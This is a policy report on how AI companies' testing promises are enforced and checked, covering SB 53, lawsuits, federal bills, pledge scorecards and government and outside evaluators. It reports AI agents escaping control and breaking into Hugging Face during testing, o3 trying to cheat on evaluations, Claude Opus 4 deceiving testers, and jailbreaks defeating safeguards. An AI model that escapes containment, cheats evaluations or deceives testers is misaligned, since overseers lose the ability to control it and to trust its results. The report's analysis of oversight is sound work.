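A company's promise to test can become a legal duty in several ways. The most direct is through California's SB 53, which penalizes developers that break their own published frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has tried twice to get the state to enforce it. In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

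The second complaint, in September, was easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

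If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it kept its promise to assign them, but SB 53 also requires a summary of the results by the day of release. If a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The missing tiers don't show that OpenAI skipped any tests, and publishing them might not have changed any of the three launches.

The dispute also shows a weakness in punishing companies for breaking their own rules, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The Midas Project could point to the missing tiers because OpenAI had said exactly what it would do. A company's lawyers may conclude that its next framework should be less specific. Illinois's auditors could counter that pressure by publicly recommending improvements, but they cannot order a company to adopt a stricter rule.

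Consumer-protection law lets a state sue over what a company told the public. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of secure test environments and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

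According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

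The fines that Bonta seeks are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The other remedies he seeks matter more. He wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which would reduce the incentive to cut corners. He also wants a court order to stop the practices, which would give the state a power over testing that it lacks under SB 53. The judge could require better isolation and monitoring before OpenAI tests its next model, and could punish disobedience as contempt of court.

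To prove public nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI interfered with rights that the public shares, whatever the company had promised about its safeguards. Florida had already filed a suit in June over the safety of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), that suit has ten counts, including strict liability and misrepresentation, names Sam Altman personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

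Governments can also require tests in their contracts to buy AI. An agency could refuse to pay for a model until an outside evaluator had tested it, and could cancel the contract if the company had lied about the tests. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. Adding tests to contracts is quick because it needs no new statute, but it gives a company little reason to test a model that it doesn't sell to the government.

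Private groups have also begun to sue. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and "must be stopped". Much of its evidence comes from the defendants, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

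The nonprofits' suit will be hard to win. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and fear of a future disaster does not count. Judges may also hesitate to halt an industry while Congress is debating how to regulate it. If the suit did succeed, companies might publish fewer warnings because their earlier ones had been used against them.

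New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek fines but, as Wilson Sonsini points out, has no such clause. A plaintiff who lost money might therefore argue that violating SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice.

### The proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported a bill, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026). The June 2026 executive order on AI security relies on voluntary cooperation.

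Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft would write the three states' approach into federal law. It would also add a product-safety compliance system in the tradition of the Consumer Product Safety Act, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Product-safety law is based on the idea that buyers cannot inspect products themselves, which is also the reason to doubt that customers will reward careful AI testing. By October the two representatives' FRONTIER Act had become the main bill on the subject.

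Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

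The numbers resemble those in SB 53, the California law, which requires companies to plan for and disclose a *material* risk of that size. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to prove an *imminent* risk of that size before it can act. Imminence is hard to prove for a weapons risk before release. A model might make it much easier for a small group to produce a virus, yet officials could have no evidence that any particular group was about to try.

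In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The administration has already used export controls to cut off two Anthropic models, and a new statute with a narrow test might discourage it from using such broad powers again. However, a company facing an order under the draft would get a hearing before a judge and a known standard of proof.

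The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A federal law could remove Illinois's audits without replacing them with an equally strong check.

Amodei's November outline goes further than his company's draft. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training as well as releases. The power to block training could have applied to the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face. But the outline leaves out the hardest parts, including how much evidence the government would need and how quickly a company could appeal.

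### The argument over mandatory testing

A legal minimum for testing that binds companies equally removes much of the reward for testing less. In the two-company example, both companies would earn more under such a rule, and the public, which has no say in either company's schedule, would gain even more. Neither company would have to trust the other's promise or make an agreement with its rival that might break antitrust law.

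Critics reply that the companies asking for such rules may be seeking regulatory capture, bending regulation to protect themselves from competition. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, objects that the states' shared template may suit the largest developers but still affect the small firms that build on their models.

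The $500 million revenue threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting small developers from the main duties. A startup that rents a large company's model doesn't have to write a framework, though it may have to wait longer for the model or pay more. Regulatory capture can also make a law too weak. An established company may support modest federal duties because it prefers them to strict state ones, so it is better to judge a bill by what it requires than by who supports it.

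A regulator could also be captured because few people understand both frontier models and regulation. At least one person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves are natural in a small field, but they give a regulator good reason to set conflict-of-interest rules before it hires.

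Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. If American law held every American model back for eight weeks, a Chinese developer could use those weeks to catch up. A country can apply its tests to anyone who sells there, as the EU does, so that foreign sellers have no advantage in its own market. But it cannot easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model that a foreign company released without the tests. An eight-week delay would matter much more if the American lead were three months than if it were a year. Limiting the longest tests to models that are clearly more capable than anything already available would make the delay less damaging, because foreign rivals would have nothing equivalent to offer in the meantime.

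For smaller countries, the main worry is losing access. Britain's business secretary made this argument against mandatory testing in December 2026. A company could respond to a British requirement by launching elsewhere first, which would leave British hospitals and businesses with older models. It could also show UK AISI only what the law required, instead of voluntarily sharing models early.

Companies do sometimes withhold products over regulation. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European rules, although its complaint mainly concerned data protection. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so Britain has less power to impose requirements. But voluntary access also has drawbacks. UK AISI had so little time with Astra that it could not complete part of its work, and no British law entitled it to more time. Britain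 could reduce the risk of companies withholding models by accepting tests they had already completed for the EU or the United States, since leaving Britain out would then save them little work.

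## Studies that score whether companies keep their promises

No official body enforces most of the promises that AI companies have made about testing, so outside researchers and campaigners have checked them. The scores are low. Sixteen companies showed publicly that they had kept, on average, about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. A typical safety framework scores below 20% on criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear power. But the scores depend mainly on what companies publish, and none measures whether a promise made a company test for longer or release a model differently.

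### The White House pledge, item by item

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own wording, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The promise of red teaming became three questions: whether the company had attacked its own models, whether it had brought in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests covered every danger the pledge named, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, asked these questions about all 16 signers (15 from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024).

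A company scored a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Wang and colleagues read blog posts, research papers, system cards and policies, and used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so many of these scores must have been close calls.

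The mean score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13.3%), though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, with an average of 92.2%. Many earned these points automatically because they don't make models that produce sound or pictures. The eight that do averaged 83.9%.

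The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues report an average score for this commitment of 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists it among eleven companies with no points, but the score sheet gives it full marks.

Companies also scored badly on testing, averaging 35% for red teaming. Seven showed that they had tested their models internally and eight showed that they had used outside testers, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered every danger in the pledge. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations.

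Some of the signers mostly build on other companies' models, so these averages understate what frontier developers have shown. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 67% on red teaming. Across all 30 questions they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The only funding mentioned in the paper's acknowledgments is co-author Rishi Bommasani's Stanford fellowship.

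### Grading frameworks and whole companies

A company whose safety framework promises little can keep every promise and still do little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore scored the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applying 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it leaves out, 10% for barely mentioning it, 50% for moderate detail and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" earns a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

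The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the existing provisions behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median. This partly answers an objection companies might raise, that nuclear power had decades to develop such practices and AI has had only a few years.

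All six researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

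The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers much more than frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged these grades, and no company scored higher than a C+.

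| Company | White House pledge, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

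Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns, which is some evidence that they disclose and promise more than the others. Below them, the order depends on the scoring method. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it describes threat scenarios in more detail and Google's uses more discretionary wording. But AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also counted safety research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

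According to the index's graders, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, some volunteers attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, which measures the added danger more directly than a score on virology questions. The graders also noted that almost no company had an independent review of its own safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and the outside testers finished only after many of its staff had been using the model for some time.

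Changes in the grades call for more caution. Between the winter and summer editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. But the institute had added indicators for military use and serious incidents, and xAI had failed to return the survey for the first time, so some of the decline may come from how the grades were measured. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. Better evidence of erosion comes from the companies' frameworks, where the graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

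The institute also has a stake in the results. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they cannot explain the large gaps between companies. A bigger weakness is that the individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how far the seven experts disagreed. Rost cites V-Dem, a project that rates countries' political systems, as a better example because it uses a statistical model to measure disagreement among its experts. The index could publish the spread of grades without naming the graders.

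### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signers and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

Four more companies had joined by then. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signers. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics, which also signed, appear on neither list. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Neither company seems to have faced any consequence beyond a bad grade.

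### A safety report on the day of release

Outsiders can also check whether a company publishes a safety report when it releases a model. Companies that signed the White House pledge agreed to publish one for every major new model it covers, and those that signed the Seoul commitments promised to be open about their risk assessments. Three launches in 2025 tested these promises.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model yet. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card, its name for a system card. A week earlier, a Google spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch, and a longer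 report in late June.

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). The company described the March model as a preview. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed report for each family of models, after the family became generally available. Gülen (2025) wrote in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google reported only on models it considered past the experimental stage.

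This defence depends on a label that Google chooses. In a later version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google renamed the March model "Experimental" to distinguish it from a newer one. The public could use the model throughout, whatever its name, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. Any help the model could have given someone making a weapon was therefore available in April as well as in June.

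A model card can be late even if the tests were done on time. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that Google either had not finished testing or was holding back the results until the full release. The first would be much more serious, but outsiders could not tell which was true. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked it to count any public access as deployment, publish reports on a fixed schedule, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that UK AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

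OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini, for which it published a report that week, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI also referred CyberScoop to a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing only for models more powerful than the industry's frontier. OpenAI may be right on a literal reading of the White House pledge. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than the earlier GPT-4o, and safety tests had placed some of GPT-4o's risks below OpenAI's thresholds. Without a report, outsiders could not check whether GPT-4.1 had stayed below them.

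Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI does not appear to have explained the omission. A draft of the framework also set specific thresholds, which Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

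Reporting seems to have improved in 2026, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day it released the model, and Anthropic did the same for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models, although the company had not published a card for GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, shows when each card was last updated, so it can't establish whether a card was late. The Future of Life Institute found little or nothing to assess about how DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud test for risks. The improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic may not be due to their pledges, because SB 53 now requires a summary of risk assessments by the day of release.

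### What the scores leave out

The three weeks Gemini went without a model card are little evidence of how long Google tested it, and every score based on public documents has the same problem. Wang and colleagues give zero to a company that tests for eight weeks and publishes nothing, but one that tests for two days and describes the work well can get full marks. They acknowledge that only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies may even be right to publish nothing about how they secure model weights, since a detailed description would help a thief.

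Vague promises are harder to score. Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to work on "protecting children", but the pledge did not define success, so Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step. They gave Meta the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Stelling and colleagues are stricter about wording, but they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company can therefore earn high marks for a precise threshold that is set too high for any dangerous model to reach.

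The scores also cannot show whether a pledge changed anything, because Wang and colleagues measured behaviour at the end of 2024 and have no matching score from before July 2023. The first seven signers averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Signing early could explain this gap, but so could differences that existed before the pledge. The White House began with the most prominent developers, some of which already tested their models and published the results, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices suited the pledge better.

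A score from before the pledge would help, but it would not be enough to show that the pledge changed what companies did. Suppose OpenAI had scored 60% before the pledge and 83% after it. During those 18 months, its models also became more capable, its business customers multiplied, and governments began drafting laws. Any of these could have led it to test and publish more.

### How to measure release decisions

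None of these studies measures release decisions. The closest item in the White House study scores whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Google and Inflection received the point partly because those teams assess models before launch, but the item does not cover whether a team ever stopped a launch.

A study of whether testing affects releases would examine launches instead of documents. Before testing a model, each company would give an outside evaluator its planned release date, the tests it intended to run and the results that would make it delay the release. After the launch, the evaluator would record how long the tests took, what they found, and whether the company had changed the date, the safeguards or who would get access. Two researchers who did not know which company they were judging would then read the internal records and decide whether a test result, an unfinished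 product or something else caused each change. The companies could keep the details confidential as long as the evaluator could publish the totals.

Researchers could try this with the White House accord, because its six signers are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Suppose the signers' average testing time rose from four weeks before the accord took effect to six weeks afterwards, while the other companies' rose from four weeks to five. The accord's estimated effect would be one extra week of testing, the difference between the signers' two-week increase and the other companies' one-week increase. This estimate would be reliable only if both groups' testing times would have changed by the same amount without the accord. Researchers could partly check this by comparing the groups over several earlier launches.

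The sample would still be small. If each of the six signers launched three models a year, the study would have only 18 launches a year, and a single ten-week delay would raise that year's average by more than half a week. Researchers would need several years of records, and they would have to start collecting them before the audits begin, because a company asked afterwards for its original launch date has an incentive to give one that suits it.

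## What government and outside testers were allowed to test, and what changed

Government specialists and outside evaluators have tested the models themselves, whereas scorecards judge companies by what they publish. Some of this testing took place before release, and some with the safeguards removed. The findings have led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix weaknesses, in one case within a working day. But none of these testers can hold back a release, and the number of days they had is rarely made public.

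### Five agreements with the American government

American government testing began with an institute that the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. The institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Each company was to give the institute its major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

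The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to fit its own priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements now "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually creates no duty that a court would enforce.

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

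Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, so testers who want to measure that ability need a version that will reply. OpenAI had this problem when Astra refused many questions on one biology test. Testers also need the version with full safeguards to find out whether they can bypass the refusals.

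CAISI's position soon weakened. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the three new agreements, and in June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind that instruction, and reported that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. By August the next director, Chris Fall, had reportedly left too.

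Members of Congress from both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the removals and the blocked reports.

The ban was either partial or temporary. NIST's list of updates includes later notices about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. American buyers can learn something about a foreign competitor from those assessments. They would learn more about the products they mostly use if CAISI published its results on American models, and companies would then have a commercial reason to fear a bad result.

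### The June order and its unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The review has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
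2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials. The decision rests on classified benchmarks of the model's ability in cybersecurity.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which can use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

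The developer can then release the model when it likes, without official approval. The order expressly does not authorise any licence or clearance requirement.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could hand over its model two days before sending it to a bank or a power company and still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo. The period ends when the company first releases the model to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public launch, so officials could have more time with the model before then if they kept their access after the period ended.

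The order covers only cybersecurity, so a model with dangerous knowledge of virology but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify for this review. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believe this assigns a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

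On 3 August an official said the framework was finished but described none of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official did not explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

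The next day Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. In September a coalition from the left and right asked for it to be published. Developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Small developers that haven't seen the rules can't prepare for a review as their larger rivals can.

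CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and there is no sign that the White House has published it since. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) complained that there was still no public definition of a covered model and that nobody outside government could tell what qualifies a company as a trusted partner.

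The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because a company that knew the test problems could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the abilities that worry the NSA would interest foreign intelligence services. But the government could publish the procedure without the problems, so that outsiders would know how long a review lasts, which companies have agreed to it and whether a company must wait for the result. This would also help the companies, since each is more likely to wait if it can see that its competitors are waiting.

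The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges each model against it. If the benchmark is flawed, no outside expert could notice. The federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE's check the work, because they already hold government contracts and security clearances and take no money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. But an extra check would take time, and a 30-day limit leaves little to spare.

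Participation also burdens the company. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask about a model's design, its training data and the results of earlier attacks on it. It also warns that the review will miss dangers if important developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the time allowed is too short.

### CAISI's lack of power over releases

CAISI tests models only when companies agree to it, and it cannot delay a release. A company can release a model despite unfavorable findings, and no public rule requires it to wait for the findings. In September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*), and CAISI changed its name again. In late November, its web page, NIST's *Center for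 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still described voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations.

CAISI can pass its findings to agencies that have the power to act on them. In June the government used export controls against two Anthropic models, and CAISI had a part in the return of one, Fable 5. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to help evaluate AI during purchasing. An agency that sees a bad result could refuse to buy the model. Neither route gives CAISI a veto, and both depend on officials at other agencies who may have other priorities.

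CAISI can also influence how companies test. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift, the help a model gives with a dangerous task. An official method would make human uplift trials easier to compare, and a court or an auditor might later treat it as the normal standard of care.

Companies have cooperated without being forced to. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 was released on 9 July, and that Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But these launches followed the export controls on Anthropic, so the companies may have cooperated partly out of fear of similar treatment. Transformer argues that American vetting has little influence over what happens to models. That fairly describes CAISI's formal role, but an agency without a veto still has some influence if it finds a flaw and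 persuades the company to fix it.

### Britain's testers and the American review

The UK government founded UK AISI in 2023, and leading companies have let it test models before release since then. It has no more legal power over a release than CAISI. In September 2026, it also began to lose access.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Cairncross's office made the request. A senior official told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It said the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the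 government to widen access.

On 22 September, two days before Politico reported the request, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI would not get to test these models either. The institute can still study any model that is sold to the public, but it loses the chance to report a weakness before criminals can look for it, and it may also lose access to the versions without safeguards.

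The official's account doesn't quite fit every launch. UK AISI examined Astra before its release on 3 September, though it ran out of time. American testers may have gone first and used up the weeks the British needed, but neither OpenAI nor the White House has published a schedule that would confirm this.

The US government has some reason to limit early access. A model that can break into browsers is dangerous if it leaks, and each extra organisation that holds it makes a leak more likely. But testing takes longer if the institutes go one after the other. Suppose each institute needs three weeks, and the company plans to launch four weeks after the model is ready. If the American and British institutes work at the same time, both finish a week before the launch. If the Americans go first, the British get only one of the three weeks they need, unless the company postpones the launch.

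### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have gained access while UK AISI has been losing it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

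METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and its strongest sanction is to publish a critical report or leave. Banks, by contrast, must by law show examiners their records, and the regulator can order them to change a dangerous practice. Redactions described as "narrow" can also remove a great deal, as they did from METR's October study of Anthropic's research.

In November OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a research nonprofit; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

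These terms are better than the ones METR accepted in August 2025, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication. METR wrote that their review had not changed its conclusions, but readers could not verify this. A right to delay a report may matter as much as a right to edit it. If OpenAI asked for an eight-week delay and the assessor agreed, customers could build products on a model before learning of a serious weakness in it.

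METR now works inside both companies, so it could tell each whether the other had finished its tests. Neither company has announced that METR may do this. The accord that six companies signed in September also calls for outside auditors. METR might be an obvious candidate, but it is a small nonprofit with a limited number of qualified people.

### What the tests changed

System cards and testers' own reports give a partial record of the access testers have had since 2024. The table draws on two joint reports by the American and British institutes, METR's reports on o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, and the accounts of later work cited above. The American institute appears as CAISI throughout.

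| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Kind of access | Finding | Release outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | CAISI and UK AISI | Unknown | Pre-release model | Known jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most American tests | No change known |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | CAISI and UK AISI | Unknown | Pre-release model | Solved 45% of the Americans' cybersecurity tasks, against 35% for the best earlier model tested | No change known |
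| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR | About 21 days | Earlier version | Tried to cheat in 1–2% of attempts | No change known |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Unknown | Early version | Frequent deception; Apollo advised against releasing that version | Anthropic released a later, retrained version |
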